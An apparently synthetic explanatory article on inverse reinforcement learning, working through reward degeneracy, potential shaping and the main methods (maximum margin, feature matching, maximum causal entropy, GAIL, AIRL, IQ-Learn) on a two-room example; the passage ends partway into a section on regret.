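# Interpreting reward functions learned by inverse reinforcement learning

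## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action available in each situation, or state, and a decision-maker guided by it tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Researchers call the decision-maker the *expert*, regardless of its skill and whether it is a taxi driver, a mouse or a computer program. They call the recorded sequences of its states and actions *demonstrations*. Arora and Doshi (2018) describe the task as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour, so that nobody has to write the reward function by hand.

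In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward, and an algorithm finds, by trial and error, behaviour that earns a lot of it. The reward is easy to write for chess, where a win can count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. For most tasks outside games, nobody knows quite what to write. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images requires a non-trivial reward function, and that most real tasks, especially those involving people, require far more complicated ones. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example. A driver balances several aims and would struggle to say how much weight each one gets, but anyone can record the driving.

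Economists study the same problem in *dynamic discrete choice*, a branch of econometrics. They infer what people want from the choices they make over time, then ask how the same people would respond to a new tax or rule. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they have arrived at nearly the same equations.

### States, policies and returns

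Both fields describe the expert's circumstances as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the *dynamics* $p(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

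Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, left and right, by pressing one of two buttons. Button a keeps the agent where it is, and button b moves it to the other room. Each step that starts in the right room gives a reward of 1, and each step that starts in the left room gives 0, whichever button the agent presses. The discount factor is 0.5. The rooms are the states, the buttons are the actions, and the dynamics are deterministic.

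A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy traces out a trajectory, and the *return* of the trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by powers of the discount:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

An agent that starts in the right room and never leaves collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2. An agent that starts in the left room and moves immediately gets 0 on the first step, then 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 1.

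The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there. The *Q-value* is the return it can expect if it takes some particular action first and follows the policy afterwards:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E_\pi[G\mid s_0=s],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

Subtracting the state's value from the Q-value gives the *advantage*, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, which is how much the agent gains or loses by taking action $a$ now compared with following its policy from that state. If the policy is always to head for the right room, pressing button a in the left room wastes a step. Its Q-value is 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the value of the left room is 1, so the advantage is −0.5.

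A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value in any state. In the two rooms, the only optimal policy is to always head right.

### Experts who are not consistent

An optimal policy picks one action in each state with certainty, unless several actions tie for best. Real experts vary their actions, and Rawat and Rust note that this causes a statistical problem. A model that gives probability zero to something the expert did cannot explain the data, so one accidental button press would rule out every reward under which that press was a mistake.

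The usual remedy is the *soft-optimal policy*, which maximises return plus a bonus for unpredictability. At each step the bonus is $\alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$, where $H=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$ is the entropy of the policy in that state. Entropy is zero when the agent is sure to take one particular action, and largest when it chooses uniformly at random. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the bonus counts. The solution has a compact form:

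$$V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}$$

Here $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ as before, except that $V$ is now the soft value. Better actions are more likely, and no action has probability zero. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, the policy approaches the ordinary optimal policy, and as $\alpha$ grows, it approaches choosing actions uniformly at random.

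The soft advantage, $Q-V$, equals $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$. It is negative for every action, even the best one, because $V$ includes the entropy bonus for the current step, while $Q$ is the value after choosing a particular action and excludes that bonus.

Now set the entropy weight to 1 and solve the two rooms. In each room one button leads left and the other leads right, so

$$V_L=\log\left(e^{0.5V_L}+e^{0.5V_R}\right),\qquad V_R=1+\log\left(e^{0.5V_L}+e^{0.5V_R}\right)$$

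It follows that $V_R=V_L+1$. Putting this back into the equation for the left room gives $V_L=0.5V_L+\log(1+e^{0.5})$, hence $V_L=2\log(1+e^{0.5})=1.948$ and $V_R=2.948$. In either room, the probability of pressing the button that leads to the right room is

$$\frac{e^{0.5V_R}}{e^{0.5V_L}+e^{0.5V_R}}=\frac{e^{0.5}}{1+e^{0.5}}=0.622$$

That means button b in the left room and button a in the right room. The remaining 0.378 goes to the button that leads left.

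These soft values include an entropy bonus, so they are not ordinary returns. In the left room, reward contributes 0.622 of the 1.948, and the entropy bonus contributes the other 1.326. The reward contribution happens to equal the probability because the discount is 0.5.

### The problem run backwards

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem partly with people and animals in mind, whose rewards nobody can observe directly. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it its standard mathematical form. The solver is given the whole decision process except the reward, along with either the expert's entire policy or, more realistically, a finite set of trajectories. It has to return a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal.

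A reward of zero everywhere is a useless solution to the problem as stated. Every trajectory then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. This reward accounts equally well for a mouse that runs towards the cheese and one that runs away.

Zero is only the most embarrassing case. For rewards that depend on the state alone, Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Seoul National University, derives Ng and Russell's test of whether a candidate reward fits. Write $a_1$ for the action the expert takes. The expert is optimal exactly when

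$$\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a_1)V^\pi(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V^\pi(s')\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

In words, the expert's action must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. The reward for the current state cancels out of this comparison because the agent receives it whichever action it takes.

For an expert who always heads for the right room, the test uses the rewards $r_L$ in the left room and $r_R$ in the right. The values are $r_L+r_R$ on the left and $2r_R$ on the right, so the inequality reduces to $r_R\ge r_L$. Rewards of 0 on the left and 1 on the right satisfy it, as do 0 and 0, or −5 and 40. Even unlimited observations of this expert behaving optimally would show only that it likes the right room at least as much as the left.

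Ng and Russell called this *degeneracy* and treated it as the key difficulty. They proposed heuristics for choosing among the rewards consistent with the observed policy, preferring one that separates that policy as sharply as possible from other policies. Such a heuristic selects a single reward but adds no evidence that it is the expert's own.

An inconsistent expert gives more information about the reward than one who always acts optimally. Under soft optimality, a reward of zero predicts a 50–50 split between the buttons, so an expert who goes right 62.2% of the time rules it out. The size of the reward also affects behavior. With a reward of 2 in the right room, the expert would go right 73.1% of the time, whereas a strictly optimal agent would behave just as before. How often the expert makes mistakes is therefore evidence of how much it cares about the reward. But the problem remains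 ill-posed, meaning that the data do not single out one answer.

### Another reward for the same behaviour

We call the rewards of 0 and 1 the *room reward*. Anyone who knows the expert's policy can construct a competing reward function without inference by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it, $\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. In the two rooms, this *log-policy reward* is $\log 0.622=-0.474$ for the button that leads right and $\log 0.378=-0.974$ for the button that leads left.

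We can check that it yields the same behaviour by guessing a soft value of zero in both rooms. The Q-values then equal the rewards, and the soft value they imply is $\log(0.622+0.378)=\log 1=0$, which matches the guess. The soft-optimal policy is therefore $e^{\hat r(s,a)}$, which equals $\pi(a\mid s)$. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It fits any observed policy perfectly, provided every action has nonzero probability.

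| Room | Button | Leads to | Room reward | Soft Q-value (room reward) | Probability | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | a | Left | 0 | 0.974 | 0.378 | −0.974 |
| Left | b | Right | 0 | 1.474 | 0.622 | −0.474 |
| Right | a | Right | 1 | 2.474 | 0.622 | −0.474 |
| Right | b | Left | 1 | 1.974 | 0.378 | −0.974 |

The two reward columns look unrelated. One depends on the room and ignores the button, while the other is the same pair of numbers in both rooms, in opposite order. What connects them is *potential shaping*. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and add to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the state the agent arrives in, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

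$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Nearly all the added terms cancel along a trajectory. The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and later terms cancel the same way, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every trajectory from a given starting state gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking and the best policy stay the same. Soft-optimal policies don't change either, because the entropy bonus does not involve $\Phi$.

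*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potentials for a practical purpose. Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learning program towards its goal, but some of these rewards backfire. In the two-room example, suppose the agent receives a bonus of 3 each time it enters the right room and no penalty for leaving. Staying in the right room still returns 2, but walking out and back in forever returns 3.33, so an optimal agent keeps moving between the rooms. A potential that is higher in the right room also rewards entering, but it penalises leaving and staying, which removes the advantage of circling. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless one knows more about the decision process, any change other than adding potential-based rewards or multiplying the reward by a positive number may alter the optimal policy.

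Shaping the room reward with the soft value as the potential gives exactly the log-policy reward. The potential $\Phi$ is 1.948 in the left room and 2.948 in the right room. For button b, the shaped reward is 0 + 0.5 × 2.948 − 1.948 = −0.474 in the left room and 1 + 0.5 × 1.948 − 2.948 = −0.974 in the right room. The other two entries are calculated the same way. This holds for any reward when the entropy weight is 1, because $\log\pi$ then equals $Q-V$, and expanding $Q$ gives $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, which is the shaping formula with $\Phi=V$. If the dynamics are random, the average of $V(s')$ over next states replaces $V(s')$.

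Since $\Phi$ is arbitrary, infinitely many other rewards explain the expert's behavior equally well, and no amount of observing the expert in these rooms will distinguish between them.

### What people want a learned reward for

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Imitating the expert in the same surroundings requires only a reward whose best policy is the expert's. The log-policy reward meets this weak requirement perfectly, but a reward of zero does not, because it gives an agent no reason to prefer the expert's behaviour to any other. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the road and traffic. Their method can reproduce the driver's behaviour by matching the discounted totals of those features, which, as Rawat and Rust note, does not require the right weights. One can even fit a policy directly to the recorded actions,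 without learning a reward. Ng and Russell argued for learning the reward because a short reward function can often replace a long list of what to do in each situation.

Predicting or producing behaviour in a new setting takes more than a summary of past behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2021) give the example of a car joining a freeway. Learning from recorded trajectories how a typical driver weighs safety against speed makes it possible to anticipate the next driver at the merge. Economists extrapolate further from their data. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for a summary of past purchases to show much about the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed what the owners would do under other rates. In the model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising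 the tax on fuel left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions.

For this job the reward has to rank behaviours correctly under dynamics the expert never faced, so the choice between the room reward and the log-policy reward matters. Suppose the buttons are swapped, so that button a now moves the agent to the other room and button b keeps it where it is, while the room reward, discount and entropy weight stay the same. Someone with the room reward can solve the new problem from scratch. The log-policy reward, however, consists of four numbers that depend, through the term $\gamma\Phi(s')$, on where each button led before the swap. Rewards that rank behaviours the same way under one set of dynamics can therefore rank them differently under another.

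The most demanding use of a learned reward is to explain what the expert wants. Ng and Russell had this use in mind from the start, as a way to find the reward that a natural system is optimising. A reward that succeeds in other uses does not necessarily succeed in this one. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. This is good evidence that the reward improves recommendations, but it does not establish whether the parameters describe what travellers care about.

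An explanation also depends on assumptions about the expert that the behaviour alone cannot verify, including assumptions about its beliefs. The expert acts on what it believes about the dynamics, so an odd choice may come from an odd reward or a mistaken belief. In work on professional tennis cited by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues (2025) took the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, and inferred what servers believed about the effect of serving to one side or the other. When both the reward and the beliefs are unknown, either could explain the same serves.

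Three models explain the expert's inconsistency in different ways. In the two rooms, the expert presses the button that leads left 37.8% of the time. In the economists' model, the expert always does what is best for it, and it goes left when it has a private reason the observer can't see. In the entropy model, it values being unpredictable, though Rawat and Rust find no clear economic motive for this. In a third model, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, the expert makes mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose it more reward. For the two rooms, all three models give exactly 0.622 and 0.378 from the same room reward, but they differ on whether the expert wanted to go left.

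## How the main methods compute a reward from demonstrations

An IRL algorithm has to find rewards that explain the expert's behaviour and then choose one to return. Most methods belong to one of four families, which differ in how they do each step. The two rooms are small enough to run all four by hand and compare the results.

### Maximum margin

The first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* take the expert's entire policy as given and assume that it is optimal. Among the rewards that pass the optimality test, Ng and Russell prefer the one under which the expert's action $a_1$ beats the next best action by the widest total margin:

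$$\max_r\ \sum_s\Big[Q^\pi(s,a_1)-\max_{a\neq a_1}Q^\pi(s,a)\Big]-\lambda\sum_s|r(s)|\qquad\text{with } |r(s)|\le r_{\max}$$

Doubling every reward doubles every gap, so the margin could grow without limit if $r_{\max}$ did not bound the rewards. The term with $\lambda$, a number the user chooses, pushes the solution towards small rewards and zeros in many states. Once the policy is fixed, the Q-values are linear in the reward, so a standard linear-programming solver finds the answer in a single run.

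For an expert who always heads for the right room, the gap in each room is $0.5(r_R-r_L)$, so the total margin is $r_R-r_L$. With a bound of 1, the solution assigns −1 to the left room and 1 to the right if $\lambda$ is below 1, and 0 to both if $\lambda$ is above 1. The demonstrations require only $r_R\ge r_L$, so $\lambda$ determines whether the rewards differ, and the bound makes that difference 2.

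*Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, explains that Ng and Russell replaced the table of rewards with a weighted sum of *features* for cases where the expert is known only from sampled trajectories. Features are measurable properties of a state, such as a car's speed or lane.

### Matching feature counts

To copy the expert, Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, match the discounted total of each feature along its trajectories. They call these totals the *feature expectations* of a policy:

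$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

If the reward is $w\cdot\phi(s)$, the expected return of a policy $\pi$ is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the policy's vector of feature expectations. A policy with the same feature expectations as the expert therefore earns the same expected return, whatever the weights are. If the two vectors are within a distance $\epsilon$, the expected returns differ by at most $\epsilon$, provided the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1.

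The algorithm collects policies until some mixture of them comes close enough:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is $\epsilon$ or less.
4. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

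Abbeel and Ng prove that, with $k$ features, the loop ends after a number of rounds proportional to $k/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$, up to a logarithmic factor. The true reward can lie slightly outside the span of the features, but performance then falls in proportion to the largest error.

The inconsistent expert from the two rooms goes right 62.2% of the time. In this example, the only feature is "in the right room". Starting from the left room, the expert is in the right room with probability 0.622 at every later step. The discounts on those steps (0.5, 0.25 and so on) add up to 1, so the expert's feature expectation is 0.622. A policy that presses buttons at random has a feature expectation of 0.5.

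If the algorithm starts from the random policy, step 2 returns a weight of 1 with a margin of 0.122. The optimal policy for that weight always heads right and scores 1. The expert's score of 0.622 now lies between the scores of the two policies, so no weight makes the expert look better than both. The largest margin the algorithm can find is 0, at a weight of 0, and it stops. To imitate the expert, it picks one of the two policies at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it throughout. It heads right with probability 0.245 and otherwise presses buttons at random, which gives an average score of 0.622.

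When the learned policies match the expert perfectly, the last weight vector is 0, which gives a reward that explains none of the expert's behaviour. Each weight vector only gives a search direction from the policies found so far towards the expert's.

### Maximum entropy

Many policies, and many rewards, produce the same feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way to choose among them in 2008, and Ziebart extended it to random dynamics in 2010. The rule is to match the expert's feature expectations and otherwise be as unpredictable as possible, so that the model contains no pattern the data did not call for. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a constrained problem:

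$$\max_\pi\ H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(\pi)=\mu_E,\qquad H(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_E$ is the expert's feature expectations and $H(\pi)$ is the *causal entropy*, the discounted sum of the policy's entropy at each step. No reward appears in this problem. It enters through the standard technique for constraints, which gives each one a multiplier $\theta$ and moves it into the objective:

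$$H(\pi)+\theta\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\big)$$

For a fixed $\theta$, maximising this over policies means maximising return under the reward $\theta\cdot\phi$ plus an entropy bonus, so the multipliers $\theta$ are the reward weights. The solution is the soft-optimal policy for that reward, with an entropy weight of 1.

Maximum likelihood leads to the same weights and makes the gradient easy to derive. The discounted log-probability of the expert's actions is

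$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E_E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

and $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ equals the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. The value terms cancel along the trajectory just as the potentials did in reward shaping, and only the first remains:

$$L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\mu_E-\mathbb E[V_\theta(s_0)]$$

The soft value $V_\theta(s_0)$ is the largest achievable total of $\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)$ and $H(\pi)$ from the starting state. When $\theta$ changes a little, the best policy changes too, but that has no first-order effect because the policy is already at its maximum. The derivative of the expected soft value is therefore the policy's own feature expectations, which gives

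$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mu_E-\mu(\pi_\theta)$$

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus those of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward weights. The algorithm starts with initial weights, solves for that policy, and computes its feature counts. It then raises the weight of any feature the expert collects more of than the policy does, and repeats the process with the updated weights.

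In the two-room example, the soft value of the left room is $2\log(1+e^{\theta/2})$. Its derivative, $e^{\theta/2}/(1+e^{\theta/2})$, is the model's discounted time in the right room. At a weight of 0 this is 0.5, compared with the expert's 0.622, so the gradient is 0.122. With a step size of 4, the first three updates raise the weight from 0 to 0.49, 0.74 and 0.86, and the model's discounted time from 0.5 to 0.561, 0.591 and 0.606. The model's discounted time matches the expert's when the weight reaches 1, which is the room reward.

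The learned weight is measured in units of entropy per discounted step. A weight of 1 means that the expert behaves as though a step in the right room is worth one unit of entropy, or unpredictability. At the solution, a policy that spent slightly more time in that room would lose entropy at a rate of one unit per additional discounted step. An expert with a reward of 2 and an entropy weight of 2 would press the buttons just as often, so the method would again return 1.

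The word "causal" matters when the dynamics are random. The 2008 version makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its return, which is correct for deterministic dynamics. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Weighting each trajectory by its chance of occurring and by the exponential of its return gives the sure button $e=2.72$ and the gamble $(1+e^2)/2=4.19$, so the model predicts that a risk-neutral expert will gamble 61% of the time. Gleave and Toyer trace the problem to the entropy of the whole trajectory, which counts the environment's randomness as if it came from the policy. Causal entropy includes only the randomness in the expert's choices, and a model that uses it predicts 50–50. An observer who applied the wrong version to a 50–50 expert would conclude that the expert values the gamble's prizes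 less than it does.

The likelihood form also works without hand-picked features. A neural network can compute the reward, and its gradient then takes the place of the feature vector. Every update of the weights requires solving a new reinforcement-learning problem, which takes a lot of computation.

### GAIL

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only wants to imitate the expert should pay for that inner loop. They describe behaviour by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each pair of state and action:

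$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_t\gamma^tP(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

Each policy has its own occupancy measure, so a policy that matches the expert's measure everywhere is the same as the expert's policy. Ho and Ermon showed that maximum causal entropy IRL recovers this policy when the reward can be any function of state and action. The rewards are then the Lagrange multipliers on the constraint that the learned policy's occupancy measure equals the expert's, with one multiplier for each state-action pair.

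With a finite set of demonstrations, a learner that matched $\rho_E$ exactly would never enter any state the expert happened not to visit. Ho and Ermon therefore add a *regulariser* $\psi$, a penalty on the reward function. They prove that learning a regularised reward and then optimising a policy for it produces the same policy as minimising a measure of mismatch between $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$, so an algorithm can search for the policy without first learning a reward. The choice of $\psi$ determines the measure.

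Their algorithm, GAIL, borrows its setup from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another tries to spot them. The second network, the *discriminator*, is a classifier. In the notation used here, it outputs $D(s,a)$, the probability that a pair came from the expert instead of the learner. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels.) Each round has three steps:

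1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to tell these pairs from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy with $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as the reward, limiting how far it can change in one step.

A perfectly trained discriminator outputs $\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. In the two rooms, starting on the left with a learner that presses buttons at random, the first and last rounds look like this:

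| Room | Button | Leads to | $D$ in first round | Reward in first round | Reward once learner matches expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | a | Left | 0.409 | 0.527 | 0.693 |
| Left | b | Right | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.693 |
| Right | a | Right | 0.608 | 0.936 | 0.693 |
| Right | b | Left | 0.485 | 0.663 | 0.693 |

The first rewards send the learner to the right. Once it behaves like the expert, the discriminator cannot distinguish the two, so $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and every state-action pair earns $\log 2$. A new agent trained on that constant reward would have no reason to prefer either room. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as an IRL method.

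Generative adversarial imitation learning was a large advance as an imitation method. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, and on the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while a network trained to predict the expert's actions never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. These results measure the learned policies, not the discriminator's output, which compares the expert with the current learner and changes whenever the learner does.

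### AIRL

Fu and colleagues kept the adversarial loop and changed the discriminator so that a reward would survive the end of training. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, the discriminator already contains the learner's action probabilities, and it has to learn only a function $f$:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The policy trains on $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so it maximises $f$ plus an entropy bonus. When the policy matches the expert and $D$ is 0.5, $e^f$ equals $\pi(a\mid s)$, so $f=\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

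After long adversarial training, this form of AIRL arrives at the log-policy reward. In the two rooms, that reward is −0.474 for the button that leads right and −0.974 for the other. Here $f$ is the soft advantage, so it rewards each action for resembling what the expert did in the training environment, a problem that Fu and colleagues recognised.

Their remedy is to build potential shaping into the discriminator. They split $f$ into a reward term $g$ and a shaping term made from a second network $h$:

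$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Because $g$ receives only the state, it cannot represent anything that depends on which button the expert pressed, so that part has to go into $h$. In the two-room example, staying in the left room requires $g_L-0.5h_L=-0.974$, and leaving it requires $g_L+0.5h_R-h_L=-0.474$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $h_R-h_L=1$. Staying in the right room requires $g_R-0.5h_R=-0.474$, and comparing this with the first equation gives $g_R-g_L=1$. The reward term $g$ therefore recovers the rooms' rewards, and $h$ recovers their soft values, each up to a constant.

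If $g$ also took the action as an input, the same data would not determine the split between $g$ and $h$. For example, setting $h$ to zero and $g$ to the log-policy reward would fit perfectly. The original result also requires deterministic dynamics. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of the documentation for the econirl software package, explains that $f$ depends on the state the agent actually reaches, whereas an advantage averages over all the states it might have reached.

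GAIL and AIRL also use different formulas to turn the discriminator's estimate of the ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$ into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists these formulas. Where the expert goes twice as often as the learner, GAIL assigns a reward of 1.10 and AIRL 0.69. A third method, FAIRL, assigns −1.39 there, and +0.35 where the expert goes half as often as the learner. FAIRL's reward draws the learner slightly beyond the places the expert visits and then back. All three methods train a learner to match the expert, but FAIRL penalises visits to the expert's favourite place that GAIL and AIRL reward. Chirra and colleagues also had a language model evolve new formulas, which they scored by how closely the trained policy matched the expert. The best one outperformed the older formulas in environments that were not used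 in the search. That makes sense for a training signal, but nothing in the search favoured formulas that came closer to what the expert wants.

### Inverse soft-Q learning

Adversarial training is often unstable because two networks are chasing each other. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove one of them. They observed that soft Q-values determine both the policy, by the soft-optimal formula with an entropy weight of 1, and the reward, which is what remains of the Q-value after subtracting the discounted soft value of the next state:

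$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation rearranged. Instead of searching over rewards and solving for a policy each time, IQ-Learn adjusts $Q$ directly to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{\rho_E}\big[r(s,a)-\tfrac{1}{4\alpha}r(s,a)^2\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

where $r$ stands for the expression above, $\rho_E$ is rescaled to sum to 1, and $\alpha$ now sets the strength of a penalty on large rewards. The first term favours Q-values that give the expert's steps a high reward, and the last stops the method from making everything look valuable. When the actions are discrete, each round is a single gradient step on $Q$. When they are continuous, a separate policy network follows $Q$ around. The reward comes out at the end by subtraction.

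The subtraction returns exactly 0, 0, 1 and 1 when applied to the soft Q-values of the room reward. But IQ-Learn cannot identify those Q-values from the expert's probabilities, because adding any number to both Q-values in a room changes the reward and leaves the probabilities the same. econirl shows that the added number cancels out of the part of the objective that fits the policy, so only the penalty determines which of these rewards IQ-Learn returns.

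As the penalty becomes very weak, the policy approaches the expert's, and the method selects the reward with the smallest average square over the expert's steps from all those that give this policy. For an expert starting in the left room, that average is 0.31 for the room reward and 0.50 for the log-policy reward. The minimum is 0.05, achieved by a reward of −0.31 for staying left, 0.08 for moving right, 0.30 for staying right and −0.10 for moving left. This reward gives exactly the expert's policy, but its correlation with the room reward over the expert's steps is 0.46.

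Garg and colleagues report a much better figure, a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but they acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the dynamics. The example of the two rooms shows that the method does not guarantee such a close match. IQ-Learn matched or came close to the expert's performance on five simulated robots after a single demonstration, although Chirra and colleagues describe later comparisons as mixed, with adversarial methods often doing as well or better.

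### What breaks the tie

The following table lists the rewards for the two rooms. The maximum-margin row uses an expert who always goes right, because that method requires an optimal expert. The other rows use the expert who goes right 62.2% of the time.

| Method | What settles the choice | Stay left | Move right | Stay right | Move left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | Widest gap, rewards between −1 and 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
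| Maximum causal entropy | Reward must be a multiple of the room feature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GAIL, after training | Nothing: the output compares expert and learner | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| AIRL, one network | Shaping stays inside the reward | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.47 | −0.97 |
| AIRL, split network | Reward network sees only the state (any constant may be added) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| IQ-Learn, weak penalty | Smallest average square | −0.31 | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

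Two methods, maximum causal entropy IRL and AIRL, find the room reward because the user has already ruled out rewards that depend on the button. The user does this by choosing the features in maximum causal entropy IRL and the reward network's inputs in AIRL. By doing so, the user assumes that the expert cares where it is but not how it gets there, and someone who knows the expert may have good reason to assume this. IQ-Learn's penalty is harder to defend as an assumption about any expert. Garg and colleagues offer bounded, smooth and small rewards as alternatives, and recommend them as convenient properties that work well in experiments.

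When the claim is false, the learned reward can be badly wrong. For example, a different expert might have no preference between the rooms but dislike pressing button b, which moves it, with a reward of −1 for each press. This expert presses b 26.9% of the time in either room. Starting on the left, it spends 0.35 discounted steps in the right room, compared with 0.5 for a random policy. Maximum causal entropy IRL with the room feature matches that count with a weight of −1.24, which wrongly implies that the expert dislikes the right room. If the same expert starts on the right, the weight is +1.24, which implies that it likes the right room.

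The observer might catch this mistake, because the model with a weight of −1.24 predicts that the expert will leave the right room 65% of the time, while the expert actually leaves it 27% of the time. Ho and Ermon note that, in general, a restricted set of rewards may fail to reproduce the expert's behaviour at all if no reward in the set explains it. Rewards that all fit the behaviour, such as the room reward, the log-policy reward and IQ-Learn's, produce no such mismatch to show the observer that they chose the wrong one.

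## Reading a reward as a distance to optimal behaviour

The log-policy reward is negative for both buttons, and lower for the button that the expert presses less often. It looks like a penalty for straying from good behaviour, so an agent's total score would measure how far it had strayed. For some rewards, a few lines of algebra prove that this reading is exactly right and show which policy the distance is measured from. This is sometimes the best possible policy, but more often the expert's, which may be some way from optimal.

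In mathematics, a *metric* is a distance that is zero only between identical things, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third point. Without the last condition, two learners can both be close to the expert and still be very far from each other. Most of the scores below fail at least one of these conditions.

### Regret

The wrong button in the left room has an advantage of −0.5 relative to the optimal policy under the room reward. The wrong button in the right room has the same advantage, because an agent that leaves for one step and then behaves optimally gets a return of 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 instead of 2. In both rooms, the *optimal advantage* $A^*$ is therefore 0 for the button that leads right and −0.5 for the button that leads left.

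Suppose an agent receives these advantages as its reward. With $V^*$ for the optimal values, $A^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V^*(s')]-V^*(s)$, which is the original reward shaped with $V^*$ as the potential. The added terms cancel along a trajectory as before, and this remains:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tA^*(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tr(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E[V^*(s_0)]$$

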